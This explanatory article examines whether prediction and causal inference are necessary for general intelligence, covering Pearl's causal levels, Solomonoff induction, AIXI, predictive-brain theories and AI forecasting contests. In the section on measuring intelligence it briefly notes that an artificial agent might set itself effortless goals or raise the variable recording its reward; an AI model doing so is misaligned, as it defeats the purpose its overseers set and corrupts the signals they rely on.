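# Are prediction and causal inference necessary for artificial general intelligence?

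## What do prediction, causal inference and "necessary" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability, rather than one that can only play chess or read X-rays. Some researchers think a system must be able to predict what will happen and work out what causes what to be generally intelligent. Others answer that a definition of AGI need not list these abilities separately, or that language models, the systems behind chatbots, already acquire them from text. The dispute is partly about what machines can do and partly about words, because people use "prediction" for several different tasks, and calling something "necessary" can be a claim about definitions or about facts.

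AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts and mainly uses one that covers systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test.

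### Four tasks called prediction

In the broadest sense, to predict is to assign probabilities to something not yet observed, whether or not it lies in the future. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) defines prediction as any use of data to map some features of the world to others. One of its examples is software that diagnoses eye disease from a picture of the retina.

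In arguments about AGI, "prediction" usually means one of four tasks. The first is guessing the next word of a text, and the second is guessing the next sensory input, such as the next frame from a robot's camera. In both, the right answer arrives almost immediately and nobody has to label it, so a learner can easily get a vast number of corrections. The third is predicting the result of one's own action, which requires comparing several options when only one will be carried out. A driver, for example, considers where the car will be if she brakes and where it will be if she doesn't. The fourth is forecasting real events whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as whether a government will fall before the summer. No text can contain the answer in advance, and corrections come slowly, so a person who is very good at guessing the next word may still be bad at forecasting.

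Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next word. They first cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes in the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that could follow. Suppose the text so far is "she took an aspirin and her headache" and the next token is "went". If the network gave "went" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln(0.2), about 1.6; at a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The training program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. To produce text, software draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers usually then train the network further with feedback, which makes answers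 more likely if people rated them highly or an automatic check found them correct, so a finished chatbot is no longer purely a predictor of text.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) contrasts this training, whose target is patterns in text, with the search for causes, which needs evidence about causal relations. The contrast is fair as a description of the target, but much of the disagreement about language models is about what a network has to learn to reach that target.

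### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and most of the literature on causes in AI uses his scheme. Questions of association are about what goes with what, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease (Pearl 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*). Questions of intervention are about what happens if somebody acts, such as "Will my headache go if I take aspirin?" Counterfactual questions are about how a case with a known outcome would have gone if something had been different, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped the headache?"

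Association and intervention have different notation. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where we observe X, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines X with a fixed value and leaving the rest of the system alone. For example, a storm is likely when a barometer's needle drops, so P(storm | low needle) is high. Pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause a storm, so P(storm | do(low needle)) is the ordinary frequency of storms.

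With barometers nobody gets this wrong. Medical records are harder. Take 1,000 patients with some disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
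| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Of the 500 treated patients 165 died, which is 33%. Of the 500 untreated patients 100 died, which is 20%. Someone who knew only whether each patient had the treatment would do well to bet on more deaths among the treated, and if doctors carried on as before the bet would keep paying off. Yet the treatment lowers the death rate in severe and mild cases alike. If doctors treated all 1,000 patients, 200 of the severe cases and 25 of the mild ones would die, 22.5% in total. If they treated nobody, the figure would be 35%. (Under the doctors' actual practice it is 26.5%.)

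The two ways of calculating differ only in their weights:

P(death | treated) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

P(death | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

Severe cases make up 80% of the patients whom doctors chose to treat, but 50% of all patients. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. It makes both treatment and death more likely, so the two are correlated in the records even though treatment prevents deaths. When severity is the only confounder, we can correct for it by calculating the death rate separately for each level of severity z, then averaging the rates, weighted by each level's share of all patients: P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

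A predictor that is right about who dies can therefore lead a hospital to withhold a treatment that works. With severity among its inputs, this predictor would have got the direction right, but somebody has to know to include severity. Even then, greater accuracy does not always improve the estimate of a treatment's effect. In *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025) simulated patients whose health status, treatment and risk of death were all available to the predictor. A random forest, a flexible method, predicted the outcome better than a simple linear model but gave a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. It made large errors for untreated patients in bad health, of whom there were few.

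A model's predictions can also be accurate even when decisions based on them cause harm. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor might withhold radiotherapy from these patients, thinking they will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients die sooner without radiotherapy than they would have with it, and a study that checked the model's predictions would find them accurate. The doctor needed predictions of survival both with and without radiotherapy, which van Amsterdam and colleagues call "prediction under intervention".

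In that phrase, prediction overlaps with causal inference. Predicting the result of one's own action means estimating P(Y | do(X)), which is a question at Pearl's second level. Hernán and colleagues go further and argue that for some decisions the distinction between prediction and causal inference becomes unnecessary. A program that plays Go has the rules and the full board position, and can run as many practice games as needed, so it can predict the position after any move. In a hospital, by contrast, nobody knows all the rules by which a drug affects a kidney patient's chances, and doctors cannot try every dose on the same person.

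Even a perfect experiment may not answer a counterfactual question. Suppose that among 100 severe cases, 60 die without treatment and 40 die with it. Would treatment have saved a patient who went untreated and died? If treatment rescues 20 people and makes no difference to the other 80, the chance that it would have saved her is 20 in 60, or one third. If it instead rescues all 60 who would otherwise have died and kills the 40 who would have lived, it would certainly have saved her. The second possibility is medically far-fetched, but a randomised trial would show the same two death rates in both. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the rule that information at a lower level does not in general settle a question at a higher one.

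### Causal inference, causal reasoning and causal discovery

Writers classify causal tasks differently. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts both discovering causal structure and estimating effects as causal reasoning, while *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) treats them as separate skills with a separate test for each. In the hospital example, if nobody knew how severity, treatment and death were connected, finding out which affects which would be causal discovery. Calculating the 22.5% figure from the table, on the assumption that severity is the only confounder, is causal inference. Causal reasoning is the use of causal knowledge from any source. A nurse who has read that the drug saves lives and concludes that a shortage will lead to deaths is reasoning causally without having inferred anything from data.

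This difference matters a lot for language models because their training text is full of causal conclusions that people have already reached. A correct answer about aspirin is evidence that a model can use such a conclusion, but much weaker evidence that it could have reached the conclusion from patient records.

Causal inference also needs more than records. It relies on assumptions such as the one about severity. Pearl notes that with three variables arranged in this way, no data on those variables could confirm or refute that assumption. Hernán and colleagues show how a wrong assumption can mislead, using the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths. Birthweight is associated with both smoking and death, so an algorithm that looks only at associations has as much reason to adjust for it as for any confounder. But smoking itself lowers birthweight. Adjusting for birthweight produces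 the odd result that, among small babies, those of smokers die less often, presumably because the others are small for more serious reasons. A human expert knows to leave birthweight out because she knows that smoking affects it.

### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that AGI needs prediction or causal reasoning can mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

The ability may be necessary by definition, just as a widow must once have been married. Someone may decline to call a system generally intelligent if it cannot answer "what if" questions, however much useful work it does. Experiments cannot refute this definition. One can only argue that it is a bad way to use the term, for instance because it excludes systems that everyone would treat as AGI in practice.

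The ability may instead be necessary for performance. A runner needs a beating heart to finish a marathon, though the rules of the race mention only the distance. This is a claim about how the world works, and a single runner who finished with a mechanical pump instead would disprove it. For AGI, the counterexample would be a system that performed generally without the ability. A mathematical proof could rule out such a system, but only for the kinds of agent and task that the proof covers. An ability can also be necessary without being sufficient, as a beating heart is for finishing a marathon.

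The weakest claim is that the ability is a useful marker of general intelligence. Driving examiners may ask for parallel parking because people who can do it usually have the car under control, although some good drivers rarely park that way. That inference fails for a learner who has practised only parking. Similarly, a high score on a forecasting test might go with broad ability in most systems but be weak evidence of it in a program built only for forecasting.

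These claims are easy to confuse. Pearl argues that systems limited to association cannot reason about interventions and so cannot be the basis for "strong AI", meaning roughly human-level intelligence. This conclusion follows almost at once if answering "what if" questions is part of what human-level intelligence means. But if answering them is a means to doing other things well, Pearl also needs to argue that no other means would work.

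The word "component" is also ambiguous. In engineering it usually means a removable part, such as a fuel pump. Pearl describes something of this sort for causal questions, an "inference engine" that takes in data, assumptions and a query and returns an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues also write of the "components" of general intelligence, but they mean ten broad abilities, such as working memory, which they assess by setting tasks. A system can have an ability without having a part devoted to it.

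An even weaker claim is that information about causes can be recovered from what a system does. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent keeps choosing well when its surroundings change in many different ways, its policy (the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does) is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. An outsider could vary the surroundings, note where the agent's choice changes, and use those points to work out which variables affect which. Similarly, if a taxi driver always finds the best route, whatever roads are closed, someone who knew her choice for every possible set of closures could work out much of the street map. That would not mean that she has a map or could draw one.

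## Why do some researchers say that intelligence is the ability to predict?

Some researchers think prediction is the main part of intelligence, or even all of it. Computer scientists have reached this view by asking what a perfect learner would do, and neuroscientists by asking what the brain is for. Others want a single test of intelligence for people, animals and machines, and have chosen prediction because all three do it.

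### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting how any sequence of data will continue. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it combines two old rules for choosing between explanations. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every theory that fits but gives the simpler ones more weight.

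An explanation, for Solomonoff, is a computer program that prints the data so far and then carries on printing. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the total weight of a string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next symbol is b is then M(xb) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs printing b next.

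In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to show why simplicity has to come in. Nearly everyone continues it with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its fifth value is 58. Suppose only three programs fitted the data, with these (invented) lengths:

| Program | Length | Next number | Probability |
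|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 each time | 10 bits | 10 | 79.5% |
| Repeat 2, 4, 6, 8 | 12 bits | 2 | 19.9% |
| The long formula | 17 bits | 58 | 0.6% |

If the next number were 58, that would rule out the two shorter programs, and the long formula would have all the weight. The real method does this with infinitely many programs.

For a string of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff's probabilities are also guaranteed to approach the true ones if some program could calculate the true probability of each next digit. The expected squared differences between the two, summed over the whole string, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total stays below 350 however long the string gets, so the differences must shrink towards zero. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) stresses this rapid convergence and describes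 universal prediction as a basis for intelligence.

No computer can run the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will eventually print the data or run for ever without doing so. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for the long formula, the method might favour 58. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that changing the language alters the bound on errors only by a constant, and that even a terrible choice eventually succeeds. That can take a long time, though. A predictor that a computer can run must also be complicated itself to handle complicated data. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that the simplest program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity is roughly that complex too.

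### Prediction and compression

The complexity in that proof is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because they have no pattern, so the program would have to contain the whole list.

Finding a pattern in data lets us both shorten the data and predict how they continue. The two abilities are interchangeable. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability p, we can store that symbol in about −log₂(p) bits. Storing "went" in the sentence about the aspirin takes 2.3 bits at a probability of 0.2 and 1 bit at 0.5. Developers use this number of bits, in different units, as the penalty in training, so training a network to predict text better is the same as training it to compress text better.

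Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by Mahoney to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a test of text compression. At the time, the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument, could manage about 1 bit. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict which replies were likely at each point, so it could produce them and pass the Turing test. But *Universal Intelligence* raises a doubt about such tests, because a young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world and hardly any of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

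### From prediction to action

A perfect predictor would still need a way to choose what to do. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making". Hutter had combined the two in 2000 in a theoretical agent later known as AIXI. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) quotes his summary of that work, which lists sequence prediction, strategic games and several kinds of learning among the problems the theory covers.

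AIXI takes turns with its environment. It acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Before each action it considers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and picks the plan π with the highest value of

Σ_μ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ, h).

Here h is the history so far, and V is the expected total future reward from following the plan if μ is the true environment. The weight w is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigned to AIXI's observations so far. An environment therefore gets more weight if it is simple and predicted the observations well.

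AIXI predicts in two ways. It uses past predictions to work out which environment it is probably in, and it predicts the reward that each plan would bring. The second kind of prediction is about the results of its own actions, so it belongs to Pearl's level of intervention. In *universal ai as imitation*, Ortega proposes an alternative agent that doesn't maximise reward. It learns to predict whole histories of actions and observations, then draws its next action at random from its own predictions. It treats only the world's responses as evidence, not its own choice of action. For example, if it pushes a barometer's needle down, that shouldn't make it expect a storm.

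Legg and Hutter turned AIXI into a definition. Intelligence, for them, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

An agent's score is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in each environment, where each total is capped at 1 and simpler environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score more or less by construction, because the plan it picks before its first observation is the one that maximises this sum. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it does well in only one environment, which is rather complex.

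The formula has no term for prediction. How much prediction helps depends on the environment, as three of Legg and Hutter's examples show. In the first, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins if the guess is right, so predicting well is the same as earning reward. In the second, an agent on a playground slide earns a small reward at once for resting at the bottom, whereas climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Over the first two turns, resting earns 3/64 and climbing earns 1/4, so an agent that looks two steps ahead will climb, while one that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. In the third, the environment is extremely complex and hard to predict, but the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so it doesn't need to predict anything.

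So Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not include prediction. Their work supports the claim that prediction is necessary for performance, at least for an ideal agent, because no agent could get the top score across all these environments without choosing as if it had predicted the consequences. But this does not settle how the agent makes its choices. One that had learned by trial and error always to climb would do just as well on the slide, and Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Some researchers, such as Richens and Everitt, try to partly answer that question with theorems about what can be extracted from successful agents.

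### The predictive brain

According to the theory of predictive processing, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy set out in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), higher layers of the brain constantly predict the activity of the layers below them. Each layer compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends only the error back up. In an older theory of vision, information flows mostly upwards, with low-level areas detecting edges and higher areas assembling the edges into faces. Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, notes that predictive processing would explain why the brain has more connections running down than up.

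There are two ways to get rid of a prediction error. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a student who has allowed 30 minutes to walk to school and finds after 20 that she is only halfway there. She can change her prediction and expect to be late, or she can start running to make the original prediction come true.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a more general and more ambitious theory, the free energy principle. It applies to all living things, including those without brains, and says that they act so as to keep down a quantity called free energy:

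F = −ln p(o) + D.

The first term measures how surprising a sensation o is according to the creature's model of the world. It has the same form as the penalty used to train a language model. If the creature's model gives a rustle in the grass a probability of 0.05, its surprise is about 3. The second term, D, is never negative and measures how far the creature's guess about the cause of the sensation is from the best guess its model allows. The creature can reduce D by thinking harder about whether the rustle is wind or a snake, but it has to act, for example by moving away, to reduce the surprise of what it senses next.

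Popular books have brought the idea to many more readers than journal articles have. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that prediction is the main function of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Suppose somebody secretly moved the handle of your front door by an inch or so. You would notice when you got home, even if you had never consciously thought about where the handle was, so Hawkins concludes that your brain must have been predicting its position. He also thinks that behaviour is only a sign of intelligence, because a person lying still in the dark can be thinking intelligently.

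Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, extends the argument to both language models and life in general in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He describes intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. On this view, networks trained to guess the next word learned to translate, answer questions and write programs because so many tasks can be put as a question about what comes next. For example, being able to multiply helps a lot in guessing what follows "23 times 47 is". The success of these networks is good evidence that training on prediction can produce broad abilities, but weaker evidence that nothing else could. Agüera y Arcas's description of intelligence also includes influence, which goes beyond prediction.

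Gamez, who is sympathetic to predictive theories of the brain, writes that there is little evidence for them, although they fit what we know of the brain and of our own experience. Even conclusive evidence that brains work mainly by prediction wouldn't prove that machines must work the same way, just as the flight of birds doesn't prove that aeroplanes must flap their wings. It would be a reason to treat prediction as a useful marker of intelligence in animals, and a hint that intelligence may be hard to achieve without it.

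A well-known puzzle is why a creature whose only aim was to avoid prediction errors wouldn't stay in a dark, silent room, where it could correctly predict that nothing would happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on the creature's model. Evolution has given animals models in which being well fed is likely and starving in the dark is not, so hunger counts as a prediction error and drives them to look for food. Others add that exploring now can make the world less surprising later.

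The first answer explains why the animal leaves the room, but it changes the meaning of "prediction". An accurate forecaster sitting in the dark with no food would predict hunger. The animal has to keep "predicting" a full stomach despite the evidence, so the prediction works like a desire. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold house "predicts" 20 degrees in the same sense. If predictions can be goals, then all purposeful behaviour involves prediction, but it no longer follows that an intelligent creature is one that predicts accurately.

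### Measuring intelligence by prediction

Gamez wants to measure intelligence, and he argues that scoring predictions separates how well an agent understands its environment from what it wants and how strong it is. He objects to Legg and Hutter's method of scoring intelligence by goals and rewards because success also depends on other things. Suppose two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. That agent gets the reward, although it is no more intelligent than the other. An artificial agent might also set itself goals that need no effort, or increase the variable that records its reward.

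Gamez (2025), in *P*, hypothesizes that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. He adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment, then uses Kolmogorov complexity to adjust for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. Without an adjustment like this, an agent could get a very high score by repeatedly predicting that a blank wall will stay blank.

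An earlier version of the measure, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, shows how the arithmetic can work. There, Gamez compares the probabilities p that an agent predicted for its own future inputs with the probabilities q that actually held:

match = 1 − √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²).

Gamez gives each prediction a match score from 0 (completely wrong) to 1 (perfect). He tried this on a simple agent in a maze, with sensors that report whether the next square holds a wall, a reward or nothing. An agent with no experience gives each of the three a probability of one third. If the next square is certain to hold a wall, that prediction scores about 0.35. Once the agent has learned this, its prediction scores 1. Gamez adds up the match scores and multiplies the total by the compressed length of the predictions divided by their original length. A thousand identical predictions compress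 to almost nothing, so their final score is very low.

He makes a similar correction across environments. If an agent scores 100 in each of two nearly identical mazes, he roughly halves the total of 200, but if the environments have little in common, he leaves it almost unchanged. He calls the result crystallised intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence. In the maze trial, he could calculate both as the agent explored.

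The 2025 paper reports two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent predicting time-series data (measurements taken one after another). The algorithm was able to score both agents, which showed that the measure is practical. To show that the score tracks general intelligence, Gamez would need to compare it with something else, such as how well the same agents cope with a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. He also acknowledges that the earlier version of the measure had some loopholes. Random guesses earned credit, as the 0.35 above illustrates, and a program could inflate its score by creating thousands of internal counters and correctly predicting that each would go up by one.

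The nearest thing to a human check comes from an older test that Legg and Hutter describe, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test. It consists of letter sequences graded by complexity. An easy one is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two sequences alternate and the next letter is g. People who took the test got what Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable results. Ordinary intelligence tests contain similar puzzles, and Chen reports Gamez's argument that people who predict better are therefore likely to get higher IQ scores. This supports prediction as a marker in humans. With machines the inference is shakier, since a programmer can write software that completes letter sequences and does nothing else. (Tests of real-world forecasting, and SuperARC, a recent test based on compression, raise the same difficulty.)

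Legg and Hutter's main complaint about the C-Test is that the person taking it cannot affect what comes next. To succeed in the real world, they write, one must be more than "an insightful spectator". *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) offers a way to put numbers on the difference. It defines "bi-predictability" as the information that an observation S and an action A together give about the outcome S′, divided by the total uncertainty in all three. The information on top has two parts:

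MI(S, A; S′) = MI(S; S′) + MI(A; S′ | S).

The first part is what one could have predicted just by watching, and the second is what knowing the action adds. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent presses its switch half the time at random. If the switch works, we can't predict whether the lamp will be on next from whether it was on before, unless we also know whether the agent pressed the switch. The first part is then 0 bits and the second is 1. If the switch is broken and the lamp stays as it was, the first part is 1 bit and the second is 0. Total uncertainty is 3 bits either way, so bi-predictability is always one third. A single score for predictability can therefore be the same for an agent that fully controls the lamp and one that has no influence over it.

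### Is predicting well enough?

Chen gives two examples to argue against defining intelligence as prediction. The first is a weather model, which predicts very well but controls nothing, and which few people would call intelligent. In the second, two people both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella, and the other gets soaked. If intelligence is only prediction, the two people are equally intelligent.

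A defender could accept both conclusions. Gamez's scores are relative to a set of environments, so a weather model can be very intelligent about weather and unintelligent about everything else. The person without the umbrella may not mind getting wet, and then it seems wrong to call her less intelligent. If she does mind but doesn't connect the rain with the umbrella, she has failed to predict what would happen to her if she left it at home. The difficult case is someone who foresees getting wet, would hate it, and still goes out without an umbrella. We might call her foolish, or say that she understands the situation but lacks willpower.

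Both examples show that prediction may not be sufficient for intelligence, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. Chen reports an argument that prediction is necessary because an agent without it would in effect act at random. However, a thermostat that switches on the heating whenever the room is cold doesn't act at random, even though it makes no forecast in the ordinary sense.

Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, is that being intelligent means both predicting accurately and benefiting from acting on those predictions. He divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction is slow and needs no outside trigger, as when someone plans a journey and revises the plan on the way. Reactive prediction is fast, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. The ability to benefit from predictions, which he calls "gainability", consists of thinking of possible actions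 and judging how good their results would be.

To compare definitions, Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that one should ask of a scientific definition whether it is satisfactory, rather than whether it is true. Zoologists, for instance, replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which had included whales, with one that was more useful to them. Carnap had four criteria. A definition should stay fairly similar to the existing use of the word, be exact, be fruitful (lead to general laws and, in Chen's version, to tests) and be simple. Chen's verdicts come out roughly like this:

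| Criterion | Prediction alone | Prediction and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Poor, because it includes weather models | Better, because action counts |
| Exactness | Some doubts, as people say "a better harvest" where machines give numbers | Better, as it is closer to how people use predictions |
| Fruitfulness | High, as predictions are easy to check | High, as simulated worlds can test both parts |
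| Simplicity | Very high | Slightly lower |

As an example of such a test, Chen suggests putting a laundry robot in a simulated house with changeable weather. The tester asks the robot when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, which tests prediction, and then checks how wet the clothes are at the end.

This proposal makes prediction necessary by definition, so we need to ask whether the definition is a good one. One problem is that benefit depends on more than intelligence. Chen imagines two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One reserves all the oil presses cheaply and rents them out at a profit, which Chen takes to show that she is more intelligent. But the other might have had the same idea and no money for a deposit. Gamez's example of the heavy rock raises the same problem, with strength rather than wealth as the other factor.

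Luck is another problem. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note, except on the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots them. A sensible player will have learned to say "yes" by then, while someone who never noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive. A definition based on benefit can rank the sensible player as more intelligent only if "benefit" means the benefit one could reasonably expect, and intelligence then depends mostly on prediction again.

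Chen also tries to answer critics who say that prediction cannot explain learning or creativity. Learning is easier to explain than creativity. Solomonoff's method learns whenever new data rule out a program, Gamez treats fluid intelligence as the speed at which predictions improve, and Chen explains learning as the updating of a system of predictions.

Creativity is harder to explain as prediction, because a person must have an idea before she can predict where it will lead. AIXI avoids this problem because it has unlimited computing power and considers every possible plan, but real agents can consider only a few. Chen treats creativity as part of gainability. A student who thinks of ten solutions to a mathematical problem, for example, is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who thinks of two. Chen adds that someone who comes up with many possible actions would count as highly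 intelligent even if her predictions were inaccurate. That is plausible, but it conflicts with his own definition, which requires accurate prediction as well as benefit.

It is also hard to accept Chen's view that the AI agents now in wide commercial use cannot count as intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. A coding agent that proposes several fixes for a bug, tries one and changes its plan when the test fails is doing much of what he means by both terms. Chen could reply that the agent gains nothing for itself by fixing the bug. But he accepts that a person who works hard only for her family's benefit is acting intelligently, so it is not clear why an agent working for its user should be different.

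## How well do AI systems predict, and does that measure general intelligence?

In 2025 Elon Musk said that "the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence". He was promoting the FutureX results of Grok 4, a language model from his company xAI. FutureX tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet. Musk had a commercial interest in the idea. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, its demonstrations included a forecast of baseball's next World Series, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI also made a deal for Grok to power Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Put Grok In Charge Of The Future*.

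The remark treats forecasting as the best marker of intelligence. If it is right, the systems that forecast well should be the same ones that are good at most other things. There is now a lot of evidence on how well AI systems forecast, but less on how forecasting relates to their other abilities.

### How to score a forecast

Grok gave the Los Angeles Dodgers the best chance of winning the World Series, at 21.6%. They won, but one result is very weak evidence about whether 21.6% was a good estimate. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

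The most common rule for scoring forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Before the 2026 Senate election in Iowa, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance. The price on the betting site Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. If he had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket over 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still too close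 to call.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, −ln(p), the same penalty used in language-model training, where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In Iowa it comes to 0.65 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for Polymarket. The log score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong outcome much more heavily. Raising a forecaster's confidence in the wrong outcome from 99% to 99.99% increases the Brier score only from 0.98 to almost exactly 1, but doubles the log score from 4.6 to 9.2.

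Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, forecasting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives a worse 0.25.

A forecasting score means little without a comparison, because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise, where a perfect record is unimpressive. So testers compare forecasters on the same questions and include some whose ability we already roughly know, such as professionals or ordinary members of the public.

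Questions used to test AI systems must also have answers that nobody knows yet. A language model may have read who won last year's election during training, or may find the answer with a search tool, so a good score would not show that it can predict. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) avoided this problem by comparing four leading models with a bookmaker on football matches that had not yet been played. Each model searched the web and forecast all 104 of the tournament's matches. This kind of test rules out memorised answers, but a model can still copy somebody else's forecast.

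### AI systems against human forecasters

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest run by the website Metaculus and open to both humans and bots. In September 2025 the best AI system, from the British start-up Mantic, came eighth. NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reported that it scored over 80% of the top human forecasters' average. A year later AI systems took the top two places.

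The order shifted, though. On 20 August 2026, a few weeks before the end, a bot was leading with 661 points, but humans were second and third with 621 and 588. The contest has only about fifty questions, so a few surprising outcomes can rearrange the top places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

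Rank in a contest like this also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers. In the spring 2026 cup, a fairly simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters, which put it in the lower half of that group. Everyone who beat it had therefore answered a large share of the questions, unlike most of the people below it.

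Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In spring 2026 the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, which included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of the bot team against the professionals in each season, where zero would be a tie:

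| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
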